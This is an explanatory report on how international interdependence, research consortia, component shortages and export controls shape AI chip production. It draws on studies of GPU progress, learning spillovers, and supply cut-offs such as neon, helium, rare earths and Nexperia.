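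Competition law addresses the separate danger that companies meeting to discuss research will also discuss prices. American law lets courts weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against its harm to competition. If the partners notify the government of the venture, anyone who later wins a case against it can generally claim only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. The EU automatically permits many research agreements between competitors if their combined market share is no more than 25 per cent, but all partners must normally have access to the final results.

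TSMC alone is far above that limit in foundry services. An agreement above the limit can still be legal, but the companies must judge for themselves whether its benefits justify it. Imec gives its staff guidelines on competition law, and the old international roadmap stated that it assessed technology without considering the commercial prospects of particular products. A neutral centre also helps because competitors can send their plans to its staff instead of to one another.

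### When the government withdraws

The CHIPS Act of 2022 gave the US Commerce Department $11 billion for chip research. Its largest project was the National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC), a consortium of companies, universities and government agencies. The department chose Natcast, a new non-profit, to run it, with awards worth $7.4 billion. *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes later developments.

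Natcast signed up 200 companies and universities. Paying members would have been able to use its equipment, apply for research money and join shared projects. Natcast planned a site for chip design and another in Arizona for making prototypes, as well as the EUV centre in Albany.

In August 2025 the Commerce Department cancelled Natcast's award, saying that the agreement was void because the previous administration had created Natcast in violation of federal law. Natcast dismissed all its employees and closed the next month, and the department cancelled the Albany centre's funding too. The department recovered most of the money already paid out, but $64.1 million had been spent on leases and other costs. GAO estimates that at least two years of planning were also lost because of the change.

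The NSTC still formally exists. In April 2026 the department published a charter under which it will run the centre itself. The charter lists the defence and energy departments and the National Science Foundation as members, but by May officials had not yet discussed it with any of them. GAO recommended a detailed plan and timetable, and the department agreed.

The department has moved towards investing in individual companies. For example, it has taken a stake in the light-source startup xLight and promised $500 million to SandboxAQ, which will use AI to look for new chipmaking materials. The government gets shares in return and may make money if the companies succeed. But unlike in an imec programme, other chip companies do not automatically get the right to use the results.

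Other shared projects have lost funding too. The department ended a $285 million award for an institute that was to build computer simulations of chip factories, after more than 100 companies and universities had joined. It used a clause that let it cancel "for convenience", without having to show that the institute had done anything wrong. A company with a packaging award kept meeting its targets from May 2025 to February 2026 without being paid for them, then stopped work.

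Contracts can only partly protect research from a change of government. Flanders' multi-year agreement with imec links funding to targets, which makes sudden cuts less likely. Imec's private income protects it at least as much. The Flemish grant was about 13 per cent of imec's income in 2025, so losing it would have hurt, but most of the centre's work could have continued. Natcast, by contrast, depended almost entirely on a single award.

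## How does dependence between countries affect the pace of AI hardware progress?

Dependence between countries can speed up AI hardware progress, because companies can specialise, sell to the whole world and learn from foreign firms. It can also limit output, because a shortage in one country leaves parts from other countries unused. The net effect depends partly on how "progress" is defined.

### How fast is AI hardware improving?

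The most familiar measure is the performance of a single chip. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted the curve

performance = α × e^(βt)

Here t is the year and β sets the growth rate, which gives a doubling time of ln 2 / β. For 16-bit arithmetic, which AI models use heavily, β is about 0.48, so performance doubled every 1.43 years. The performance of each year's best GPU doubled slightly faster, every 1.32 years.

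These are peak speeds from specification sheets, and real programs often run slower. Some of the growth comes from using more silicon, since Del Sozzo and colleagues count two joined dies as one GPU. They leave out the recent switch to 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, which cannot continue for long because there are few bits left to remove. "Huang's law", a popular estimate that includes this switch, is nearly twice as high.

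The speed at which GPUs can fetch data from memory improved much more slowly, doubling every 3.4 years. A faster processor therefore spends more of its time waiting for data unless it gets more or better high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

A second measure is performance per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues find growth of 41 per cent a year at release prices, but they weight all GPUs equally, regardless of sales. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, weights 24 accelerators by how much buyers spent on them. It estimates that a dollar bought 49 per cent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 per cent. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The estimate somewhat overstates performance per dollar for Google's and Amazon's chips, because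 it uses what those companies pay their manufacturing partners instead of a market price.

The third measure is the total computing power that the industry produces. Epoch AI estimates that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This amount grows faster than performance per dollar because buyers also spend more. In Epoch AI's price data, quarterly spending rose from $15.5 billion at the end of 2023 to $60.1 billion two years later.

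| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance per Nvidia data-centre GPU | 62% | 1.4 years | 2007–2025 |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips sold | 49% | 1.7 years | 2023–2025 |
| New computing power per quarter | about 150% | 9 months | Since 2024 |

A shortage of chip packaging lowers total computing power at once and probably raises prices, but it doesn't make the best chip any slower. A fall in research might take years to affect any of these three measures, but it would then affect all of them.

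### Specialisation and large markets

In the 1970s and 1980s most chip companies designed, made and tested their own products. After TSMC was founded in 1987, a company could specialise in design. About 90 per cent of chip firms now have no factories, and these firms earn a third of the industry's revenue, according to Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*. A new designer needs engineers and software but doesn't have to raise billions for a plant, and a foundry such as TSMC can fill its plant with orders from many countries.

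A larger market lowers the research cost per chip, because the research costs the same however many chips use the result. Suppose a new manufacturing process costs $10 billion to develop. If the world buys 10 million accelerators made with it, the research adds $1,000 to the cost of each. If two blocs each develop their own version and sell 5 million accelerators each, the research adds $2,000 per accelerator, and the world has paid $20 billion for one advance. The blocs could instead spend $5 billion each, but then they would probably get a worse process or get it later.

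AI companies have benefited from demand for other products that use advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12 per cent of the world's most advanced logic wafers in 2025. The rest went into phones, PCs and other products, whose buyers therefore paid for most of the factories and much of the research behind them.

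High-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, brought in 68 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and phones brought in 21 per cent, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. NVIDIA reported that its data-centre revenue had risen 110 per cent in a year. TSMC plans capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion for 2026, which would be very hard to justify if it could sell only in Taiwan.

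Common suppliers also help rivals keep up with one another. Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs have similar memory largely because both use HBM, so both companies benefit when South Korean manufacturers improve it. AMD has also caught up in 16-bit arithmetic, though mostly through its own design work. Nvidia's best GPU was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's in 2017, but by 2025 AMD's was 12 per cent faster.

### Learning that crosses borders

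As chipmakers produce more, their costs fall or their yields rise, an effect called learning by doing. Goldberg and colleagues set out to measure how much of this learning spreads between countries.

The economists use a quarterly survey in which companies without factories report what they paid foundries for wafers. The survey has 17,089 responses from 2004 to 2019 and covers about a fifth of the wafers that such companies bought worldwide. Each response gives the price, the quantity, the technology and the foundry's country, but not the foundry's name. The economists therefore treat each country's foundries as one company, which is reasonable for Taiwan, where TSMC dominates, but less so elsewhere. They leave out memory chips.

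The survey has no data on costs, so they infer them from prices. This takes a model, because a foundry that expects to learn has a reason to sell cheaply at first and gain experience. They estimate that Taiwan's prices would have been about 9 per cent higher if its foundries had ignored this benefit, and Japan's about 2 per cent higher. In the model, a foundry's cost depends on wages, chip quality, country, technology and date, multiplied by

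H^γ

where H is the foundry's experience:

H = 1 + own output of this technology + α × own output of other technologies + μ × foreign output of this technology

If γ is negative, cost falls as experience (H) grows. Each doubling of H cuts cost by a fraction 1 − 2^γ, which economists call the learning rate. Goldberg and colleagues estimated this rate three times, adding one source of experience at a time.

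| What the foundry can learn from | Learning rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Its own output of the same technology | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Also its output of other technologies | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% |
| Also foreign output of the same technology | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% |

The learning rate rises because of how latecomers set their prices. At the 90-nanometre node, prices in Taiwan and Japan started high and fell fast, while China entered later at a much lower price that fell slowly. China's low first price makes sense if it had already benefited from Taiwanese and Japanese experience, but if foundries learn only from their own output, China seems to have learned very little. Latecomers in other countries showed the same pattern.

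In the full version, γ is −0.36, α is 0.18 and μ is 0.14. This value of μ means that a foundry learns about a seventh as much from a wafer made abroad as from one of its own. But the rest of the world often makes more than seven times as many wafers as any single foundry, so foreign experience can matter more in total.

Suppose a foundry has made 100,000 wafers at one node and 200,000 at other nodes, while foreign foundries have made a million at that first node. The foundry's wafers at other nodes count as 36,000 towards its experience and the foreign wafers count as 140,000, for a total of 276,000. A newcomer that has also made 200,000 wafers at other nodes, but none at this one, has experience of 176,000, and its costs are only 18 per cent higher than the established foundry's. If the newcomer could learn nothing from abroad, its experience would be just 36,000, and its costs would be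 nearly 80 per cent higher than they are with foreign learning. The same isolation would raise the established foundry's costs by about 29 per cent.

The learning rate of 22 per cent agrees with earlier work on memory chips. Irwin and Klenow's *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994) studied DRAM, and Goldberg and colleagues give its learning rates as 20 to 30 per cent. Irwin and Klenow found that a firm learned about three times as much from its own output as from the same amount made by another firm, whether that firm was domestic or foreign. DRAM chips are much more alike than processors, which may be why more of the learning spread between firms. Irwin and Klenow's study is also better evidence about the effect of borders, because it compared domestic rivals with foreign ones. Goldberg and colleagues have only one company per country, so they can't tell whether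 knowledge spreads less easily between countries than within them.

The estimate of μ is also imprecise. Its standard error is 0.058, so a foreign wafer could plausibly be worth anything from a fortieth to a quarter of a domestic one. Goldberg and colleagues say they cannot rule out that latecomers enter at low prices because their governments subsidise the first years of production. Some of the measured effect may also come from better equipment, since a latecomer can buy a machine that ASML has already improved with TSMC's help. That is still a benefit of depending on foreign suppliers, but a government could stop it by blocking the sale of the machine. The data end in 2019, when EUV had only just entered production, so they provide little evidence about learning at the nodes that AI accelerators now use.

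In the same study, Goldberg and colleagues reviewed 58 chip policies that governments announced between 2010 and 2022. Subsidies were the most common type. China's support came to about 4.2% of one year's GDP and South Korea's to 5.1%, so China spent heavily, but not unusually for the size of its economy. The Chinese figures are especially uncertain because provinces provide much of the money.

They then used the model to look for unannounced subsidies. After adjusting for wages, quality, technology and experience, they found that foundry costs were lower than Taiwan's in every other place they studied, by 6.8 per cent in Japan, 6.6 in South Korea, 6.3 in China, 6.2 in Singapore, 4.9 in Europe and 4.3 in the United States. They interpret these gaps as production subsidies, but cheap electricity or land would produce the same gaps. The figures are therefore more useful for checking the claim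 that China is an outlier than for measuring what any government paid.

If foundries learn from production in other countries, a subsidy in one country can lower costs in others. Foreign foundries lose sales to the subsidised one but gain some of its experience, while chip buyers everywhere get lower prices. A subsidy race could then leave the world better off, particularly if foundries learn the most from their first wafers and several countries get to make them. But the race could also move production to less efficient factories. Goldberg and colleagues have not yet published the simulations that would show which effect is larger.

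### When one part runs short

An accelerator needs all of its parts, so the scarcest one limits output. Suppose that in one year the world's suppliers can provide:

- logic dies for 10 million accelerators
- packaging for 7 million
- 48 million stacks of HBM, at eight per accelerator, which is enough for 6 million

The industry can finish only 6 million accelerators, because each needs eight memory stacks and 48 million stacks are available. Doubling the supply of logic dies might cost tens of billions of dollars and would not raise output. Increasing the memory supply by 10 per cent, to 52.8 million stacks, would raise output by 600,000 accelerators. Beyond 56 million stacks, more memory would not help, because packaging capacity limits output to 7 million accelerators.

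Designers have some ways around this. If they used six stacks per accelerator instead of eight, they would have enough memory for 8 million accelerators, but packaging would limit them to 7 million. Each accelerator would have a quarter less memory, which would reduce its performance.

A country that made every part itself could also have a shortage of one of them, but dependence between countries makes the shortage harder to fix, because the companies and governments that could expand supply are not the ones losing most. If the United States subsidises logic chip factories while the supply of South Korean memory is limiting production, it gets no more accelerators that year. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for CSIS, Howell (2026) raises the possibility that today's memory shortage will lead to overcapacity. A cautious memory maker may therefore build less than its customers want,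 unless they share the risk.

### The shortages of 2026

The main constraint on AI chip production has changed at least once since 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its CoWoS lines, and memory became the limit during 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027. All three HBM suppliers had effectively sold out, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines and the EUV machines for them.

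Part of Epoch AI's evidence is the share of each input that the four big American chip designers used. In 2025 they took more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM by value, compared with 12 per cent of advanced logic. A designer could outbid a phone company for more logic wafers, but could only outbid another AI company for more HBM. The argument is sensible, though a large share doesn't prove scarcity. AI companies would use nearly all the HBM even in a glut, because hardly anyone else wants it. The sold-out order books are more convincing, as is the rise in HBM's share of the four designers' spending on chip components, from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2025. However, that share also rose because newer accelerators contain more HBM.

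Logic chips also became scarce in 2026. Nvidia's Rubin moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, where it competes for capacity with phone chips and other AI chips. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, reported in July that TSMC was short of both advanced wafers and CoWoS capacity. In October TSMC said that demand still exceeded supply, that supply would be tighter in 2027 and that chipmaking equipment was also hard to get, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. TSMC benefits when customers believe this, but it is also investing its own money based on the forecast.

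TSMC also said that its total capacity has historically grown by only about 5 to 9 per cent a year. AI computing power could grow far faster because the chips improved and because AI companies started with such a small share of advanced wafers. Starting from 12 per cent, they could double their share only three times, to 24, 48 and then 96 per cent. After that, further growth in AI computing power would require more factories or more computing power from each wafer.

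By December Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, was short of wafers, optical components and circuit boards, and was also constrained by packaging (EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put the wait for packaging equipment at eight months. Memory looks likely to stay short the longest. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese company that sells memory modules, expects the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027 and doubts that supply will match demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). His forecast was for memory in general, but HBM is a large part of the cause because it takes up factory space that could be used for ordinary DRAM.

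Production still grew despite these constraints. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's accelerators rose by about 65 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000. Output would presumably have grown faster with more memory and wafers, but nobody knows by how much, because customers often order more than they need during a shortage.

### What would self-sufficiency cost?

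The best-known estimate comes from the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies. In *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), they estimated that building a complete supply chain in each major region for the chips it was then using would require at least $1 trillion in extra investment and raise chip prices by 35 to 65 per cent.

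The association's members sell worldwide, so they had good reason to make a divided market look expensive. But they were also asking for American factory subsidies at the time, so they had no incentive to make all domestic production look wasteful. The $1 trillion estimate covers all chips, most of which are far easier to make than accelerators, and assumes that a region can get any missing technology by paying for it. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, so the estimate may be too low for the hardest steps, at least within a decade.

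Moving a single step abroad costs much less. TSMC says that its overseas plants are still more expensive to run and will reduce its profit margins for several years. Yet it expected a gross margin of about 66 per cent for the last quarter of 2026, only 0.4 points lower than in the quarter before, and it attributed the drop to both the start-up of its 2-nanometre process and the foreign plants (郑). TSMC has an interest in stressing these costs when it negotiates prices and subsidies. Its plant in Arizona also still depends on Dutch machines and Japanese materials, so the plant's costs don't measure what a second supply chain would cost.

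A lasting slowdown in innovation eventually reduces what a dollar buys by more than a one-time price rise does, because its effect compounds. Suppose division between countries raises AI chip prices once, by 50 per cent. A dollar then buys a third less performance. If performance per dollar keeps growing at 49 per cent a year, buyers return to the old level in about a year and stay about a year behind where they would have been. If instead prices don't jump but growth falls from 49 to 40 per cent a year, then after five years a dollar buys 27 per cent less than it would have, and after ten years 46 per cent less. The loss from slower growth exceeds the loss from the price rise after about six and a half years.

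The estimated increase of 35 to 65 per cent is a one-off, and so is much of the damage from lost learning. In Goldberg and colleagues' formula, cost falls by 22 per cent whenever experience doubles. A foundry that can no longer learn from abroad has less experience and therefore higher costs, but its costs still fall just as fast if its own output keeps doubling as often as before. It faces the extra cost again at the start of each new node, but the gap does not widen from one node to the next.

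A lasting slowdown would have to come mainly through research. Smaller markets would fund less of it, and separate blocs would repeat each other's work. Góes and Bekkers (2022), in *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, modelled a world in which countries pick up ideas through trade and then split into two blocs. They found losses of up to 12 per cent in some regions, and poorer regions lost the most. Their model covers whole economies, so it gives no figure for chips.

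There are also reasons to expect less damage, or even some gain. Two blocs might try different approaches where a single supply chain would have settled on one, and a government that fears dependence may pay for research that no company would fund. That money would help most in a bloc that already has good suppliers. A bloc without EUV lithography would first have to spend much of it redeveloping light sources, mirrors and photoresists that already exist elsewhere.

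## What has happened when a supply link was cut?

Since 2019, governments and wars have cut off several inputs to chip factories. These interruptions are a better guide than models to how quickly chipmakers can replace a foreign supplier. Leading chip factories kept running, though prices sometimes rose enormously. But all of these inputs were easier to replace than an EUV machine or a Taiwanese foundry.

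### Japan's controls on South Korea

In July 2019 Japan tightened its export rules for three materials that South Korean companies used to make chips and displays: photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (which etches and cleans wafers) and fluorinated polyimide, a heat-resistant plastic. Exporters needed a licence for every shipment to South Korea. Japan cited national security, but the two countries were also arguing over a South Korean court's order that Japanese companies compensate Koreans for forced labour in the 1940s.

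Kim (2024) finds in *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* that Japan never blocked these exports in practice. South Korean imports still changed immediately, and the changes differed greatly between materials. In the table, 100 is the average monthly value of imports from Japan in the 18 months before the controls.

| Material | Imports from Japan, July 2019 | Average, July 2019 to December 2020 | Japan's share of imports before | Japan's share after |
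|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 192 | 110 | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 109 | 83 | 44.6% | 39.9% |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 17 | 12 | 42.8% | 10.9% |

Kim argues that buyers stockpile when they have no other supplier and switch when they do. Nearly all photoresist came from Japan, so companies bought extra while they could. Hydrogen fluoride had other large suppliers, and the new paperwork was enough to make companies switch to them. Kim's model reproduces this pattern, but he chose its estimate of how much companies feared a ban partly to fit the same import figures. The explanation is plausible, but three materials are too few to prove it.

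Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, compared Japan's exports of these materials to South Korea with its exports to other countries and with its exports of similar products. In simplified form, they estimated

ln(exports) = β × controlled + adjustments for product, country and month

For hydrogen fluoride, β was −3.44 in the third quarter of 2019, which means exports fell by 1 − e^(−3.44), or 96.8 per cent. To check that this was not chance, the analysis was rerun 1,000 times as if the controls had applied to some other product or country, and such large falls were rare. The other two materials showed no clear effect, but their trade categories are very broad. Among photoresists, for example, the controls covered only those for EUV, which make up less than 1 per cent of their category by weight.

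South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose roughly tenfold in value, mostly because the price per kilogram went up. Samsung was buying EUV photoresist there from a joint venture between imec and Japan's JSR. Kim points out that Japan's photoresist exports to Belgium rose at the same time, and concludes that Belgium was mainly a detour for Japanese photoresist. Makioka and Zhang call the shift a successful substitution, but Kim's account is more convincing, and it means that South Korea never really replaced Japanese photoresist. Samsung did get six to ten months' supply through Belgium, which protected it from a sudden ban.

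The change in hydrogen fluoride lasted. China's share of South Korea's imports of the chemical rose from 52 per cent in 2018 to 75 per cent in 2020, according to *South Korea's reliance on Chinese semiconductor raw materials surges* (2022), an article on a gas supplier's website. But Kim finds that the value of imports from China also fell, so China had a larger share of a smaller total. Korean companies such as Soulbrain were making more hydrogen fluoride at home. In *Firm Responses to Export Controls*, Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026) find that Korean firms able to make the controlled materials expanded their production capacity but did not spend more on research. Apparently they already knew how to make the materials, and the controls gave them customers. Makioka and Zhang report that some Japanese suppliers also increased production inside South Korea.

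A year after Japan's export controls began, Asia Business Daily's *No Major Damage Reported... Ultimately, Both Countries Lose the Game* found that South Korean chipmakers had suffered little. South Korea's chip exports dipped in late 2019, but the memory market was in a slump at the time. Japan agreed to lift the controls in March 2023, after 44 months, and South Korea withdrew its complaint at the World Trade Organization (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs).

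### Why qualifying a replacement takes months

A chipmaker has to test a chemical from a new supplier before using it in production, even if it is nominally the same chemical. Traces of metal can ruin transistors, and two suppliers' "pure" hydrogen fluoride may contain different traces. The chipmaker first analyses samples in a laboratory, then uses the chemical on trial wafers. A leading chip takes roughly three months to pass through the factory, and some defects appear only when engineers test the finished chip. Others appear only after long use, so engineers also run chips hot, often for 1,000 hours, to see whether they fail early.

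Suppose the analysis takes one month, the wafers three months and the reliability test six weeks, for a total of five and a half months. If the last test reveals a problem, the supplier has to change its purification and the factory has to repeat the wafers and the test, which brings the total to ten months. Customers may also want to approve the change.

DeCarlo and Goodman (2022), in *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors*, a briefing from the US International Trade Commission, put the time needed to qualify a new supplier of the gases in lithography lasers at three to 18 months. A chipmaker has to repeat the work each time it changes supplier. Chipmakers therefore have good reason to approve a second supplier before a crisis, even if its chemicals cost more.

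### Neon and helium

DUV lithography machines use lasers filled mostly with neon. Ukraine produced about half the world's neon as a by-product of steelmaking, a legacy of Soviet industry. Its two main suppliers to American customers, Cryoin and Ingas, had stopped production by 11 March 2022, soon after Russia invaded.

South Korea's import price for neon peaked in June 2022 at $2.9 million a tonne, 24 times the January price, according to the Korean journalist Son. Yet only 23 per cent of the country's neon had come from Ukraine in 2021, while 60 per cent came from China. Losing Ukraine's supply raised the price for everyone because buyers worldwide bid for what was left.

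Chipmakers could afford the price of neon because they use so little of it. South Korea's neon imports cost $16.8 million in 2023 (KED Global's *Samsung to use recycled neon gas in chip manufacturing*, 2024). Laser makers also cut neon consumption by 25 to 70 per cent by changing software and procedures (SPIE's *Supplying noble gases for photonics in war time*). SK hynix started using Korean neon in April 2022, and by October it met 40 per cent of the company's needs (KED Global's *SK Hynix hikes use of locally produced neon gas for chip manufacture*, 2022). Samsung later planned to recycle enough neon for three-quarters of its lithography.

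By 2023 the Korean import price had fallen to $53,700 a tonne, about 2 per cent of its peak, according to *Semiconductor cold wave and the impact of localization in South Korea*, another article from the gas supplier. New production and recycling helped lower the price, but so did a slump in the chip industry, which reduced demand for the gas. Losing the same supply during a boom would probably have done more harm.

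Chipmakers had also had a warning in 2014, when neon prices reportedly rose by more than 600 per cent after Russia occupied Crimea. Some then found other suppliers or built up stocks. DeCarlo and Goodman report that by 2022 ASML got only about 20 per cent of its neon from Russia and Ukraine. But American chipmakers still got nearly all of their purest neon from Ukraine.

Taiwan came to rely more on one supplier of rare gases while neon was running short. In 2025 it bought nearly 88 per cent of its rare-gas imports from Qatar, up from 46 per cent four years earlier (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026). Then the Iran war disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and cut off about 30 per cent of the world's helium (Marketplace, *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026). Helium cools EUV machines and is used in etching, so the shortage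 reached the factories that make AI accelerators. Helium is hard to stockpile because the liquid slowly boils away.

China made the shortage worse on 10 July by temporarily banning helium exports to protect its own supply (Hsiao, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears of a prolonged Middle East supply squeeze*). By then the United States had become the largest source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data in Wang's *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (2026). All three found a new supplier within months, but they now depend heavily on the United States instead. In October the US government classed helium as a critical material, which could make it more protective of its own supply (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*).

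The helium shortage doesn't seem to have limited the number of accelerators, since production kept growing and the known bottlenecks were elsewhere. Chipmakers probably outbid other users for helium, as they had for neon.

### China's controls on metals

China refines nearly all the world's gallium and much of its germanium. Accelerators contain little of either, but some power chips and the lasers in optical links between servers need gallium. In August 2023 China began requiring export licences for both metals. Its customs service recorded no exports of either metal that month, after buyers had stocked up in July. Exports later resumed under licence, but gallium cost much more outside China than inside.

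In December 2024 China went further and banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Companies elsewhere can recover gallium from aluminium refining and germanium from zinc refining, but they need new equipment and may struggle to make money if Chinese exports return.

Rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, gave China more leverage. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for some of them, and several carmakers soon had to stop production lines because they couldn't get magnets. In October it extended the controls to some foreign-made products that contained Chinese rare earths. Under the new rules, exports for making advanced chips would have needed case-by-case approval.

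In November, under a deal between Presidents Xi and Trump, China suspended the October rare-earth rules and its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It has since extended the suspension of the rare-earth rules to 10 January 2027 (Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10*, 2026) and the suspension of the metals ban to 27 January 2027 (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). China still bans exports of these metals to American military users.

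The first suspensions lasted a year, but these extensions last only two months. The shorter term lets China repeat the threat often while it negotiates a wider trade deal. It also leaves investors unsure whether to fund a refinery outside China, which would be valuable if the ban returned but might lose money if it didn't.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips for cars and electronics. In September 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law to give itself powers over Nexperia because it feared Wingtech would move Nexperia's technology and production out of Europe. A Dutch court then suspended the company's Chinese chief executive.

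Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but packaged most of its chips in China. About 70 per cent of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). In October 2025 China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, and the company's Dutch managers stopped sending wafers there. Honda cut production in North America because it couldn't get the chips. China started to allow exports again within weeks, but the wafer shipments didn't resume.

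The Chinese unit began looking for other wafers before the end of 2025. Its top executive said it reached mass production on 300-millimetre wafers less than 11 months after the cut-off (China Daily's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, 2026). The company has an interest in saying so, but the claim is believable because the chips are fairly simple.

In July 2026 China and the Netherlands agreed that Nexperia and Wingtech should settle their dispute through talks, according to China's commerce ministry (Wang, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*). Instead, Wingtech demanded 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) from Nexperia and others (China Daily, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). In November Nexperia demanded $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, alleging that they had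 built a rival supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech rejects the allegations.

### Stockpiles and threats

| Interruption | Type of input | Stocks held | Time to find a replacement | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV photoresist, 2019 | Specialised chemical | Samsung bought 6 to 10 months' supply | Never really replaced | Very little |
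| Hydrogen fluoride, 2019 | Purified chemical | Little sign of stockpiling | Within months | Japan's share of imports fell from 43% to 11% |
| Neon, 2022 | Purified gas | Estimates varied widely | 3 to 18 months to qualify | More Korean production and recycling |
| Gallium, germanium and rare earths, from 2023 | Refined metals | Buyers rushed to stock up; amounts unclear | Probably years for new refineries | Not yet clear |
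| Nexperia, from 2025 | Simple chips | Weeks at some carmakers | Under 11 months, according to the company | Separate wafer supply in China |
| Helium, 2026 | Gas that is hard to store | Unclear | New main supplier by July | Greater dependence on the United States |

A stockpile only has to last until a replacement is ready. How long that is depends on how much of the input a factory can still buy and how far it can cut its use:

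months covered = stock / (monthly use − remaining monthly supply)

Suppose a factory has three months' stock and loses half its supply. The stock lasts 3 / (1 − 0.5), or six months, which may be just enough time to qualify another supplier. If the factory also cuts its use by a quarter, the stock lasts 3 / (0.75 − 0.5), or 12 months. But if it loses all its supply and cannot cut its use, the stock lasts only three months. Stockpiles suited neon because other countries still produced it and factories could use less.

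A threat is also more likely to lose force after a government uses it if buyers can easily switch suppliers. Most of Japan's hydrogen fluoride sales to South Korea disappeared, so Japan could not do much damage by threatening them again. But its threat to restrict photoresist was nearly as strong in 2020 as in 2019. According to Kim, South Korean companies also seem to have stockpiled or replaced some Japanese materials that the controls did not cover, so a threat can also reduce a country's sales of other goods.

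A government that wants to keep its leverage has reason to threaten more often than it acts, and to reverse course quickly when it does act. This makes past cases look milder than a real embargo would be. Japan kept approving shipments, and China granted exemptions for Nexperia's chips within weeks. In a war, neither side would have much reason to let goods through.

### Losing EUV machines or Taiwan's factories

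Factories use up gases and chemicals every day, but an EUV machine works for many years. If ASML stopped selling machines, existing factories would keep producing, and at first only their expansion would stop. If it also withdrew spare parts and engineers, output would gradually fall. No other company sells EUV machines, so a buyer could not qualify another supplier in 18 months. A second developer would know that EUV works, but would probably still need many years to catch up.

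The loss of Taiwan's foundries would be more sudden. In the best-known estimate, Bloomberg Economics (2026) finds that a war between the United States and China over the island would cost $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 per cent of world GDP. It puts the cost of a full blockade without a war at 5.3 per cent, and that of a further rise in tensions at 0.2 per cent. It considers both war and a full blockade unlikely.

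These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Taiwan makes 62 per cent of the most advanced logic chips and 31 per cent of less advanced ones. In the blockade scenario, the world loses all of these chips for a year, and industries that use them cut production roughly in proportion, by 60 per cent for advanced electronics and 30 per cent for other goods such as cars. Those industries make up 5.3 per cent of the world economy (coincidentally the same percentage as the blockade's estimated cost), so their own losses would be between 1.6 and 3.2 per cent of world output. The rest of the estimate comes from their suppliers, new tariffs and falling markets.

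The war scenario adds an end to all trade between the United States and China, 50 per cent tariffs between China and America's allies, damaged shipping and a financial shock like the one that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It also assumes that Taiwan would lose 40 per cent of its GDP, based on other modern wars. Much of the $10.6 trillion is therefore the cost of a great-power war rather than of losing chips.

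The true cost could be lower. The world lost a large part of its neon supply in 2022 without losing a similar share of its chips, and manufacturers might likewise save scarce chips for their most valuable products. Bloomberg Economics acknowledges that stockpiles could reduce the losses. The cost could also be higher, because the main estimate leaves out a Chinese ban on critical minerals, and Bloomberg calculates that a war would cost more than 15 per cent of world GDP if every industry that uses chips stopped completely. Its earlier study, *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, gave a similar total using much the same method, so it does not independently confirm the new estimate.

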